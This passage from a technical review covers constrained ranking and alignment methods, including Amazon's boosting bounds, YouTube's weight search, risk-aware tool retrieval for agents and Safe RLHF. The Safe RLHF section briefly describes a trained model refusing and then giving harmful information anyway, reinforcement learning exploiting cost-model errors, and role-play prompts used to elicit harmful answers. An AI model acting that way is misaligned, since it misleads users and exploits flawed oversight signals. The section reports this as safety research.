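They recommend a μ of at least 10,000, although 1,000 works nearly as well. The right value depends on the scale of the costs. In the 2020 paper, Momma and colleagues divide each secondary cost by its baseline value, so a bound of 0.9 means a 10% reduction. They find that μ = 10 is then enough. For a cost near 0.04, this is equivalent to a μ of roughly 6,000 without this division (10/0.04²), if the primary cost is unchanged.

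The held-out results are encouraging, but the reductions are measured against the unconstrained model's cost on the same held-out searches. The pilot therefore shows that the percentage reduction carries over to held-out searches, but it doesn't show that a fixed cost value would.

Product teams usually state their goals as gains in a metric, not as cost reductions. Momma and colleagues plotted NDCG gain against cost reduction for the models with μ = 10,000 and fitted a straight line through zero for each target. Each 1% reduction in cost corresponded to an NDCG gain of about 0.071% for popular products and 0.181% for the benefit. A 1% gain therefore requires a cost reduction of about 14% (1/0.071) for popular products and 5.5% (1/0.181) for the benefit.

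These lines fit worst at the small reductions the team needed. There are no data near 14% for the popular-products cost because even the loosest bounds cut it by about 24%, which Momma and colleagues attribute to correlation between the two targets. For the benefit, the smallest reduction was 8.1%, which brought a gain of 0.92% rather than the 1.46% the line predicts. A 5.5% reduction would therefore probably miss a 1% goal.

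### Seven models out of 144

The production-scale test used about a million searches for training and half a million for evaluation. It added two higher levels of benefit as targets, with the same 5.5% bound as the basic one. The goal was to get at least 1% more products of each kind into both the top 5 and the top 22 results while reducing purchase NDCG as little as possible. This meant raising eight counts, although the lines had been fitted to NDCG rather than to counts.

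Momma and colleagues compared the constrained method with over-weighting, which gives extra weight to training pairs from searches that contain products of the wanted kind, so those pairs have more influence on the trees. A grid over four weights would have taken too long, so they searched over weights for the first two targets and relied on correlation to lift the higher benefits. Only 7 of 144 over-weighted models met all the goals. The constrained method met them with two builds, one without constraints to find the baseline costs and one with the bounds.

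| Model | Purchase NDCG | Popular products, top 5 | Basic benefit, top 5 | Highest benefit, top 5 | Smallest of the eight gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-weighting, average of the 7 | −0.05% | +2.90% | +1.27% | +2.26% | +1.10% |
| Constrained, first build | −0.07% | +3.21% | +4.28% | +4.19% | +1.83% |
| Constrained, bounds relaxed by about a fifth | −0.03% | +2.12% | +3.13% | +3.36% | +1.26% |

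The constrained method's adjusted model lost 0.03% on purchases, the same as the best of the seven over-weighted models. Its larger gains on the benefits exceeded the goal of 1%, and the first build delivered more than four times that on one benefit. The bounds were tighter than necessary, even though the pilot data suggested that one of them was too loose. The method's advantage was that it required fewer builds. Momma and colleagues calculate that, at the grid's success rate, finding an acceptable over-weighted model would take 21 attempts on average.

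The count of two leaves out the pilot, which had 24 constrained models and a baseline. Each of them trained on 10,000 searches, so together they processed only about a quarter as many as one full build, and by that measure the saving is real. But over-weighting could have had a pilot too. Trying all 144 weight settings on 10,000 searches each would have processed as many searches as one and a half full builds, and the team could then have tested only the most promising settings at full scale. A grid also ignores the results of earlier runs, and this one had no separate weights for two of the four targets. The test therefore shows only that bounds are quicker than a blind grid search.

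Patel and Patel's work on public hotel-search data shows how much a comparison can depend on how the baseline is tuned. They compared ranking pipelines found by an automated search with a tuned LambdaMART model. Trained on the full data, one pipeline had an NDCG of 0.449 and the baseline 0.435. After they tuned the baseline again at full scale, it reached 0.454 and beat the pipeline. The pipeline won again, with 0.462, only when it had the same tuned settings. In *FairGBM*, Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) use a fairer protocol for constrained boosting, giving every method the same budget of 100 trained models.

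FairGBM also suggests a way to avoid the translation step. It too updates its multipliers once per tree, but it fits the tree to a smooth stand-in for the constraint and updates the multipliers using the true measure, as Cotter and colleagues proposed. For Amazon, that would mean updating the multiplier with the actual number of eligible products in the top 5, without needing a line to relate cost to goal. Boosting also lets Amazon use the random mixtures that theory calls for without extra storage, because dropping a model's last trees recovers its earlier versions.

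### Comparisons with stronger rivals

The 2020 paper made a better comparison using public web-search data. The primary objective was human-judged relevance, and the secondary targets were five page features, such as PageRank (a measure of how well linked a page is) and the time visitors spend on the page. Each target had to gain at least 1% while relevance lost no more than 1%. The baseline this time was a weighted sum of the same costs.

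The paper also set out a procedure for finding bounds. The first step is to train a model without constraints. Each bound is then searched for separately, with only that constraint active, and the chosen bounds are combined in one model. The separate searches can run in parallel, and the number of models to train grows in proportion to the number of targets. With ten candidate values for each of five targets, the searches require 50 models, while a full grid of weights would require 100,000. Separate searches miss interactions between constraints, so the authors chose bounds that left some margin on relevance.

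| Method | Relevance | PageRank | First quality score | Second quality score | Clicks | Time on page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | −0.82% | +10.38% | +1.16% | +1.26% | +10.87% | +12.06% |
| Weighted sum | −0.89% | +4.83% | +1.00% | +1.34% | +13.60% | +15.30% |

Of more than 200 weighted models, only the one in the table met every requirement. Its quality is comparable to the constrained model's, and it did better on three of the five targets. So suitable fixed weights existed but were hard to find, as in the classification task of Ramirez and colleagues. The constrained method's "one trial" again excludes the search for bounds. Momma and colleagues also report that an online test on product search agreed with their offline results, but they give no figures.

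*Multi-Label Learning to Rank through Multi-Objective Optimization* (Mahapatra, Dong, Momma and colleagues, 2022) compared the 2019 method with several newer algorithms. Some of these let the designer state a preferred ratio between the costs, while another, dynamic barrier gradient descent, also works with upper bounds. In a first test, the two simplest methods, fixed weights and the 2019 method, did well and the newer ones did badly. The newer algorithms recompute their weights for every tree, and the weights swung so much that training suffered. Averaging each new set of weights with the previous one largely fixed the problem.

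After that repair, some of the newer methods matched or beat the 2019 method. Mahapatra and colleagues measured hypervolume, the share of the space of possible results that a method's best trade-offs cover. On held-out e-commerce searches with two objectives, the hypervolume for NDCG was 0.95 for fixed weights, 0.97 for the 2019 method and 0.98 for smoothed barrier descent. On the public web-search data, barrier descent and the 2019 method tied at 0.97. Barrier descent is slower because it compares the gradients of all the costs at every tree. Hypervolume counts good trade-offs wherever they lie, so these figures do not show which method is most likely to stay within a given bound.

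### Distillation in place of repeated weighting

In *Multi-objective Learning to Rank by Model Distillation*, Tang, He and colleagues (2024) wanted to stop retuning weights at Airbnb every time a model changed. Their primary objective is bookings, and their secondary targets include fewer cancellations and long-term growth. They start from the same constrained problem as Amazon but solve it by distillation, which trains one model to imitate others.

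Tang and colleagues first train a specialist model for each target. No general model should outperform a specialist on its own target, so a limit on a cost becomes a limit on how much worse the final model may do than that specialist. If small changes in the scores cause only proportionally small changes in the cost, the final model can meet the limit by keeping its scores close enough to the specialist's. Tang and colleagues turn these closeness requirements into penalties and combine them. The final model then learns partly from real bookings and partly from a "soft label", a weighted average of the specialists' scores. In their system, a weight of 0.2 on the bookings and 0.8 on the soft label worked best.

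Each limit has become a fixed weight, and training never checks whether the original constraint holds. The weights in the soft label came from Airbnb's existing production system, where they had already been tuned, so the team didn't have to tune them again for distillation. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a team starting from nothing would have to set them.

The results are good for a team that is already content with its ranking. In a three-week online test, bookings rose by 0.37% and the secondary measures showed no significant change. The lack of a significant change is a weaker result than meeting a limit, because cancellations are rare and a modest increase could go undetected. Later versions can imitate the previous version's scores, which removes the need for specialists and their weights. Soft labels also make retraining more predictable. When Tang and colleagues trained models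 twice on the same data from different random starting points, the rate at which search results changed fell from 77% to 36% with soft labels.

Distillation can also handle rules that have no smooth cost. The team could promote highly rated listings by adding a bonus to either their final scores or their soft labels. For the same increase in such listings, adding the bonus to the final scores lowered NDCG by 0.5%, while adding it to the soft labels lowered NDCG by 0.1%.

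### Constrained ranking in 2026

Explicit limits have not replaced fixed weights in product search. *A Survey on E-Commerce Learning to Rank* (2024) left the Amazon method out of its experiments because the code was not public, although Momma and colleagues had planned to release it. *DCEO* (2026), on e-commerce search, still combines predicted clicks, purchases and transaction value with constant weights. Adaptive multipliers appear in newer kinds of recommender, such as generative recommenders, which produce recommendations much as a language model produces text. *LWGR* (2026) uses the ordinary rule for updating multipliers to keep a generative recommender from performing worse than a reference model.

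Other teams enforce limits after the ranker has finished. *Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for reordering each results page at Avito, a classified-advertising platform, to raise revenue under seven constraints, including ones on relevance and fraud risk. The constraint levels are the values of the current production ranking, so at least one order always satisfies them all. An exact solver took 0.6 seconds for a page of 50 items, but the site's limit is 0.05 seconds. The paper's faster algorithm swaps neighbouring items, either to raise revenue or to repair a violated constraint, and keeps the best order it finds that meets every constraint. It raised revenue by 2.6% in tests on logged searches, compared with 4.1% for the exact solver, and by 2.0% in a 14-day online test.

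Avito's constraints apply to each search separately, whereas Amazon's apply to the total over all searches. Avito's algorithm checks its constraints on each page before showing it, so they also hold on new searches. But it checks predicted relevance and predicted fraud risk, so a page can still have low relevance or high fraud risk if the predictions are wrong.

Even a well-chosen offline bound may not produce the intended business result. In *Let the Agent Steer*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned recommendation rankings at the shopping platform Shopee over seven rounds. Their offline measure of sales value improved by 18% to 42%, while the change in actual sales ranged from −3.6% to +9.2%. Some offline measures overestimated online results and others underestimated them, so a single correction factor could not fix the errors. A team that sets bounds by Amazon's method would need to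 check each secondary target online and adjust its bound separately.

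## Setting ranking weights after training at YouTube and in tool retrieval

Amazon's method applies the limits during training, so a team that wants a different limit has to train a new model. Changing a limit takes less compute if the team trains the scorers first and then adjusts only the few weights that combine their outputs.

To choose videos, YouTube first narrows its catalogue to a short list, then uses a second system to predict what the viewer would do with each candidate, such as click on it or watch it for some time. A ranking formula combines the predictions into one score. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes small neural networks that estimate how much a click would add to a viewer's long-term satisfaction, compared with leaving the page. The networks make similar estimates for secondary rewards, and the formula multiplies each of these by a weight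 and adds it to the score.

When the weights were fixed, the engineers often had to search for new ones after adding a feature or changing the model's architecture. Wu and colleagues therefore recompute the weights as training continues. They require each secondary reward to keep a minimum correlation with the combined score, measured on videos that the system randomly promoted to the top. The same architecture change moved a secondary metric by 13.15% before they launched this constraint and by 1.46% afterwards.

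Other services still set such weights by hand. Twitch's formula, described by Gu, Tavares and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming*, uses different weights for newer viewers than for dedicated ones, but sets no minimum for any metric.

### The smallest weights that meet every floor

A minimum correlation is hard to relate to a product goal. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, replaced it with a floor under an estimate of the metric itself. The name stands for Automated Constraint Targeting, and the problem is

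minimise w₁² + … + wₙ² subject to Sᵢ ≥ εᵢ for every secondary metric i

where wᵢ is the weight for metric i in the ranking formula, Sᵢ is the metric's value under the chosen weights and εᵢ is its floor. With every weight at zero, the primary score alone decides the order. Small weights therefore keep the ranking close to that order. If a metric is above its floor without help, a positive weight would only add to the sum, so its weight stays at zero. A multiplier behaves the same way when its limit has room to spare.

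This problem leaves out the primary metric and uses the size of the weights as a rough substitute for how much the floors reduce it. If engineers recorded watch time in minutes instead of seconds, they would need a weight 60 times as large for the same ranking, and a joint search over several weights could settle on a different combination. The version by Wu and colleagues minimised the average squared change in the score, which does not depend on units. The choice of units also stops mattering when the search handles one weight at a time, as in YouTube's production system.

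### Estimating a metric from random pairs

Testing every candidate weight on live viewers would take too long, and ordinary logs are biased towards videos that the current ranker already ranks highly. YouTube therefore picks two candidate videos at random for a small share of requests and shows them in prominent positions. Beutel, Chen and colleagues had run a similar experiment in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (2019), placing two random relevant items in positions two and three, in random order.

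For any set of weights, the formula gives one video of each pair the higher score. The estimate of a metric is its average over these winners. Suppose the metric is the share of videos that viewers like, and the score is predicted satisfaction plus w times the predicted chance of a like. Four invented pairs show the calculation:

| Pair | First video: satisfaction, chance of a like | Liked? | Second video: satisfaction, chance of a like | Liked? | Second video wins when |
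|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.1 | No | 0.80, 0.3 | Yes | w > 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.85, 0.1 | No | 0.60, 0.2 | Yes | w > 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.2 | Yes | 0.60, 0.1 | No | Never |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.3 | No | 0.50, 0.1 | No | Never |

At w = 0, the first video wins every pair, and viewers liked one winner in four, so the estimate is 25%. The estimate rises to 50% at w = 1 and 75% at w = 3. A search over whole numbers selects w = 1 if the floor is 40% and w = 0 if it is 20%.

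Testing another weight requires no retraining or new viewers because the predictions and reactions are already recorded. The estimate changes only when a winner changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and Chang and colleagues use a grid search instead. Searching six weights jointly, with ten values each, would require a million combinations. Their method divides the metrics into small, related groups and searches each group while keeping the other weights fixed. Three groups of two need 300 combinations, and six single metrics need 60.

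YouTube searches for each metric's weight one at a time because the metrics are only weakly correlated. When Chang and colleagues reversed the order for two metrics, they got the same weight for the first. This check matters because the published algorithm makes a single pass and tests only the current group's floors, so if the metrics were strongly correlated, a later weight could push an earlier metric back below its floor.

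The procedure repeats regularly, for example daily, so the weights follow changes in the videos and in viewers' habits. Each experimental version of the ranker also gets its own weights. Otherwise, a new model might appear to raise satisfaction only because its weights allowed a secondary metric to get worse.

### A drop of 13.40% becomes 2.25%

For the live tests, Chang and colleagues modified the production model in ways they knew would lower a secondary metric. They describe one metric only as a property of videos and the other as governing how different formats rank, and they don't publish the floors. The first metric fell by 13.40% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% (95% confidence interval 2.18% to 2.32%) with automated weights.

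The method therefore removed about five sixths of the drop. The remaining drop is almost three times the 0.8% change that routine retraining of the production model typically causes. Chang and colleagues don't report how much the correction reduced long-term satisfaction.

Under the fixed weight, the second metric rose by 0.39%, although the modification was supposed to lower it. Under the automated weights, the change was 0.03%, indistinguishable from zero. A rise does not violate a floor, but minimising the weights can still reverse it, because when a new model raises a metric without help from its weight, a smaller weight is enough to reach the floor.

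The offline estimate probably explains some of the remaining drop in the first metric. Across 100 past A/B tests, which compare two versions on separate groups of viewers, the estimate had a correlation of 0.82 with the live change in that metric. That is strong enough to choose a direction, but it leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. Correlation also ignores scale, so an estimate that always showed half of the true change would have a correlation of 1, and a weight chosen with it could still be badly wrong. Choosing the winner of two random candidates is also a weaker selection than choosing the top of a full page.

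Repeating the search does not correct such an error, because each search relies on the same kind of estimate. If the estimate is consistently too optimistic, the metric stays low every day. The usual multiplier rule, applied to the live metric, would keep raising the weight until the shortfall closed, but it would have to use noisy measurements and run separately for every experiment.

### Scoring the risk of a tool

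An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a program that searches for flights or deletes files. When a library holds thousands of tools, a retriever picks a few that suit the request and shows them to the agent. In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid showing the agent dangerous tools that the request doesn't require. A later section covers limits on what the agent does with its tools.

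The researchers gave each tool a risk level from 1 to 5. Level 1 tools only read information and have no side effects, level 2 tools make minor reversible changes or access non-sensitive personal data, and level 3 tools access sensitive data or make lasting changes. Level 4 covers irreversible actions and system-level permissions, and level 5 covers large-scale harm, system intrusion or severe loss of privacy. Three language models rated 6,108 tools from their names and descriptions. The researchers used the median when the ratings differed by at most one level, and reviewed wider disagreements themselves.

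These labels are a weak point. A human expert who rated 150 tools without seeing the labels gave the same level for 60% of them and came within one level for 77.3%. On the other 34 tools, the ratings differed by two levels or more. Most of these involved vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert considered riskier.

The re-ranker adds two small networks to an existing text encoder, which stays unchanged. One network scores how relevant a tool is to the request, and the other estimates the tool's risk from its description alone. Their joint training loss is

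L = L_relevance + μ·L_risk

The relevance part of the loss compares a correct tool with an incorrect one. It equals max(0, 0.1 − lead), where the lead is the correct tool's score minus the incorrect tool's. If the scores are 0.62 and 0.55, the lead is 0.07 and the loss is 0.03. The risk part is the average squared error of the risk estimate, with the five levels rescaled to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An estimate of 0.60 for a level 4 tool has a squared error of (0.60 − 0.75)², or 0.0225.

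Li and colleagues set μ to 0.5, but this weight does not trade relevance against safety. The two networks share no trainable parameters, so μ only scales the updates to the risk network. The trade-off comes in after training, when the system ranks tools by

relevance − λ·risk

An operator chooses the penalty coefficient λ in this formula; it does not adjust automatically to meet a limit. At λ = 0.1, with accurate risk estimates, the penalty is 0.075 for a level 4 tool and zero for a level 1 tool, so the level 4 tool ranks higher only if its relevance score is more than 0.075 higher. The operator can change λ at any time without retraining.

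### What lower exposure costs

The main test used 1,000 requests and UltraTool, a library of 2,032 tools. Each row of the table adds one component to the row above it, and λ is 0.1 in every row that includes the risk network. The last column covers only requests with a correct tool at level 3 or higher, and gives the share of those requests for which at least one such tool appeared in the top five.

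| System | NDCG, top 5 | Level 3–5 tools in top 5 | Level 4–5 tools in top 5 | Needed risky tool found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing retriever | 0.429 | 17.6% | 7.8% | – |
| Relevance network | 0.558 | 18.8% | 9.7% | 66.0% |
| With risk network | 0.551 | 13.8% | 6.3% | 50.6% |
| With smoothing across related tools | 0.562 | 14.5% | 6.2% | 48.9% |
| With rule filter | 0.522 | 7.3% | 1.9% | 39.7% |

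Improving relevance alone slightly increased exposure to dangerous tools, because they are often plausible matches. Adding the risk network then reduced exposure by five percentage points, while NDCG barely changed. Without smoothing, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 lowered exposure from 18.8% to 10.0% and NDCG from 0.558 to 0.526.

The average hides a difference between requests that need a risky tool and those that don't. On requests that don't, the risk network cut exposure from an already low 2.6% to 1.5%. On requests that do, exposure fell from 47.2% to 37.7%, but the share for which the system found a needed risky tool also fell, from two thirds to about half. Most of the improvement in the average therefore comes from requests where a risky tool may be exactly what the user wants. The risk network can't distinguish the two kinds of request because it doesn't take the request as input.

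Li and colleagues also compared their system with eight general-purpose re-rankers. The best re-ranker had an NDCG of 0.505, and 17.8% of its top-five tools were at level 3 or higher. Li and colleagues' system searched the whole library while the re-rankers ordered 100 candidates, but this did not inflate the system's score, since its NDCG on the same 100 candidates was 0.621.

### Choosing λ without stating a limit

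Setting λ to 0.1 does not set a limit on how many risky tools the agent may see. With smoothing, the same setting gave an exposure of 14.5% on UltraTool and 1.1% on a second library, Seal-Tools, where few tools are risky. Even on UltraTool alone, exposure had a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points across three training runs. If exposure rises from 14% to 17% after retraining, the operator has no basis for calling that a failure without having defined one. Ramirez and colleagues make the same objection to fixed penalties.

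The optional rule filter does set an explicit limit of one tool of level 3 or higher in the top five. This is a pointwise constraint, although the filter breaks it if too few other tools qualify to fill the list, which never happened in the tests. Applied directly to the existing retriever, with no learned risk score, the same filter reduced exposure to 6.6%, so the rule can achieve most of the reduction by itself. However, an agent that needs two risky tools for one task will get at most one of them. The filter also depends on the same labels that Li and colleagues use to measure exposure, so a wrong label would affect the filter without showing up in the measurement.

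An average limit is possible without retraining too. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, work with data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and limit the share of recommended videos that viewers flag as unwanted. Their system drops videos that score below a threshold. They choose the lowest threshold for which

(n/(n + 1))·R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average flagged share across n held-out cases and α is the limit. The extra term is a safety margin. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 1%, R may be at most about 0.90%. If new cases resemble the held-out ones, and raising the threshold never increases the flagged share, the expected share stays within the limit. In their tests the measured share was at or below the stated level for all four scoring models. A later section covers a related calibration for generated answers.

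Guaranteeing a strict limit leaves too few videos to fill the page, so De Toni and colleagues refill it with videos that the viewer has seen before and did not flag. At first this broke the limit, because people flagged some of those videos the second time. The limit held once the researchers reused only videos that the viewer had watched at least part of the first time. The threshold is also the same for everyone. People who flag a lot have a large influence on it, so the others lose more recommendations than their own limit would require.

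An operator of a tool library could likewise set a limit on exposure and find the smallest λ that meets it on held-out requests. For a 10% limit, the published results without smoothing suggest a λ of about 0.2. Li and colleagues leave each deployment to choose λ, which is reasonable where some requests need risky tools. But the operator could then set two requirements, such as at most 2% exposure on requests that need no risky tool and a 60% chance of finding one when it is needed. Without smoothing, λ = 0 exceeds that exposure limit, while λ = 0.1 finds needed risky tools less than 60% of the time. The operator would therefore have to search between those values and, if none met both requirements, train a risk network that takes the request into account.

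## Safe RLHF, or training a language model under a limit on harm

Unlike a ranker or retriever, which chooses among existing items, a language model writes its own answers, so a limit on harm has to change how likely the model is to write each one. The usual way to change these probabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score R, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If a scores 2 points higher than b, this probability is about 88%. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, while a KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model.

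A single reward score has to cover both helpfulness and harm, which often conflict. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. An answer with complete, well-organised instructions is more helpful, but one that refuses and mentions the legal risks is safer. An annotator who may state only one preference has to decide how much each quality counts. In their method, developed at Peking University, annotators judge helpfulness and harm separately, and the model is then trained under a limit on harm. They believed it was the first method to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

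### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, financial crime and privacy violation. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69% of the helpfulness judgements and 67% of the safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

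The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model C learns from the harm rankings and the safety labels together. If w is the more harmful answer in a pair and l the less harmful one, the pair adds this to the cost model's loss:

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w·C(w)) − log σ(s_l·C(l))

Here s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is small when the model ranks the pair correctly, and the other two are small when each cost has the correct sign.

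Rankings alone are not enough to set a limit, because the predicted rankings depend only on differences between costs. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the rankings unchanged but make a limit of zero much stricter. The safety labels fix the zero point. σ(C) is roughly the predicted probability that an answer is unsafe, so a cost of 0 means 50% and a cost of −3 means about 5%.

The cost models from the three training rounds put 96%, 85% and 86% of test answers on the correct side of zero, and ranked 74% to 76% of pairs correctly. In the later rounds, the limit on harm therefore relied on scores that were wrong for about one answer in seven. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it favours answers that score well, including harmful ones that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Collecting new labels in each round corrects some of these errors.

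Dai and colleagues would have liked a pointwise constraint, with a cost of at most zero for every answer the model might write. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average instead:

maximise the average of R subject to the average of C ≤ ε

They set the constraint level ε to 0 in the first round and to −3 in the second and third.

### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of prompts, and the language model samples two answers to each. The reward model and the cost model score the finished answers. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then estimates advantages. An advantage is the difference between a score and the score that PPO expected at that point in the answer. Safe RLHF computes one advantage from the rewards, A_R, and another from the costs, A_C. Leaving aside PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change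 a probability by more than 10% in one update, the training signal is

(A_R − λ·A_C)/(1 + λ)

An answer might be both more helpful and more harmful than expected, with A_R = 2 and A_C = 1. If λ is 1, the signal is 0.5 and training makes the answer more likely, but if λ is 4, the signal is −0.4 and training makes it less likely.

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one, so a growing multiplier does not make the updates larger. If the KL penalty applied only to the reward, the division would also weaken it. Dai and colleagues therefore subtract half of the penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. With a KL coefficient of β, the penalty's weight in the combined signal is (β/2 + λβ/2)/(1 + λ), which is β/2 for any λ.

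The multiplier update comes next. Average cost is noisy in a single batch, so the method uses a moving average over recent batches:

ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − ε)

The dual step size is α. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive without cutting it off at zero, but it makes the change in λ depend on λ's current size. Suppose the average cost is −1, the limit is −3 and α is 0.04. If λ is 1, it rises by about 0.08, nearly the same as under the plain rule. If λ is 0.1, it rises by only 0.0008, whereas the plain rule would add 0.08. λ can therefore shrink during a long stretch within the limit and then respond slowly to a new violation.

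The designer still chooses several numbers. Dai and colleagues changed ε between rounds, raised α from 0.01 to 0.04 after the first round, and started λ at 1, 0.5 and 1 in successive rounds.

### Three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. In each round, they sampled answers from the current model, collected labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that still led to harmful answers, for example by asking the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. The first-round model sometimes refused a request and then gave the harmful information anyway.

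Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of those from the third-round model, Beaver-v3. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs. Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the higher-rated model's answer is preferred.

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Implied win rate over Alpaca-7B | Gain in harmlessness | Implied win rate over Alpaca-7B |
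|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +364 | 89% | +238 | 80% |
| GPT-4 | +245 | 80% | +268 | 82% |

These large gains on both properties come from the whole procedure. Each round also added new labels, scorers and adversarial prompts, so the figures do not show how much the multiplier contributed. The figures also measure the share of harmful answers, whereas the constraint limits average cost. Dai and colleagues plot the costs of the evaluation answers but do not state whether their average was below −3.

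To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained models on R − ν·C with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

This agrees with the robot experiments of Spoor and colleagues, but the evidence is weaker because the grid includes no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The highest weights were also disadvantaged if the KL coefficient stayed the same, because multiplying the cost by 100 makes the KL penalty negligible. The experiment shows that the multiplier reached a good balance in a single run, but a finer search might have found a fixed weight that did as well.

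Two further comparisons concern the labels. Ordinary RLHF, trained on one overall preference per pair, made the model clearly more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Using a plain safety classifier's output as the cost also improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Dai and colleagues conclude that the rankings provide the direction for training, while the safety labels determine when the multiplier should stop increasing.

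### Research since 2023

Dai and colleagues released their data and code, and other researchers still build on them. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the released scorers to test a new algorithm on the same constrained problem, with a language model of only 70 million parameters. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation. SafeDPO, a 2025 method by Kim and colleagues, replaces the reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

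None of this work establishes whether a large developer trains its production models under such a limit. Two papers describe Meta's Llama 2 differently. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) count it among the systems that used a safety model as a constraint. Dai and colleagues write that Llama 2's approach requires people to adjust the weights on reward and cost by hand. Neither group reports that Llama 2 used a multiplier that adapts to a stated limit.

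### A final model that misses the limit

Safe RLHF uses the model from the end of training, but the plain multiplier rule controls only the average over a whole run. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains why the end of a run can be a bad place to stop. In the simplest version of its example, x moves to increase the product x·y while y moves to decrease it, and the solution is at zero. Each step changes x by α·y and y by −α·x. Each change is at right angles to the direction of the solution, so the pair circles the solution and moves further away, with its distance growing by a factor of √(1 + α²) per step. With α = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per step, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times the starting distance.

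Their second example is closer to a language model. One prompt has two possible answers, and only the first earns a reward. The limit allows the model to give the first answer at most 30% of the time, which is also how often the reference model gives it. The KL coefficient is 0.05, the correct multiplier is 1, and the best policy is the reference model itself. If the multiplier is 0.9, the best policy gives the first answer 76% of the time, and if it is 1.1, only about 5% of the time. The best policy is this sensitive to the multiplier because the KL penalty is weak. In the simulation, the plain updates never settled.

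The proposed remedy is an optimistic update, which replaces the current gradient with a forecast of the next one. For the multiplier, the forecast is twice the current excess minus the previous excess. If the excess has just fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, the update uses 0.1, so the multiplier's growth slows before the model reaches the limit. Over a run, these forecasts add up to the running total of excesses plus the current excess, apart from a constant. This is PI control, described earlier for the small test problems, with equal weights on the running total and the current excess.

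Li, Ju and Shroff prove that the final policy and multiplier converge to the solution if training can choose any probability distribution over answers. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a region around the solution, and the size of that region depends on the errors in each update. In their experiment with Alpaca-7B, they used a policy step size about five times that of Dai and colleagues, and a dual step size of 0.5 instead of 0.01 to 0.04, to make the plain method unstable. The optimistic version still met the limit, while the plain version ended up less safe.

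The experiment therefore shows that optimism makes badly chosen step sizes less damaging, not that the original settings fail. It used the forecast only for the multiplier and trained the language model with ordinary PPO, so it didn't test the full algorithm in the proof. The same reward and cost models guided the training and scored the results. Whichever update a team uses, it can save several versions of the model from late in training, measure their costs on new prompts and discard those over the limit.

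### Training two models instead of three

Safe RLHF trains three models with 7 billion parameters each: a reward model, a cost model and a language model. PPO also needs further networks to estimate advantages. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) removes one of the three models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. In this formula, an answer's reward equals β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for each prompt, where π(y) is the trained model's probability of writing answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's.

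Du and colleagues first train a helpful model π_h by ordinary DPO on the helpfulness rankings. The policy π that maximises reward minus λ times cost then satisfies

β·log(π_h(y)/π(y)) = λ·C(y) + constant

The higher an answer's cost, the lower its probability under π relative to the helpful model. The left side divided by λ therefore acts as a cost score. The second stage fits this score to the harm rankings, which trains the final model directly, without a separate cost model. A team that already has a helpful model can skip the first stage. The fixed-weight version ran on a single 96-gigabyte graphics card. Du and colleagues report that such a card is too small for the training behind Beaver-v3.

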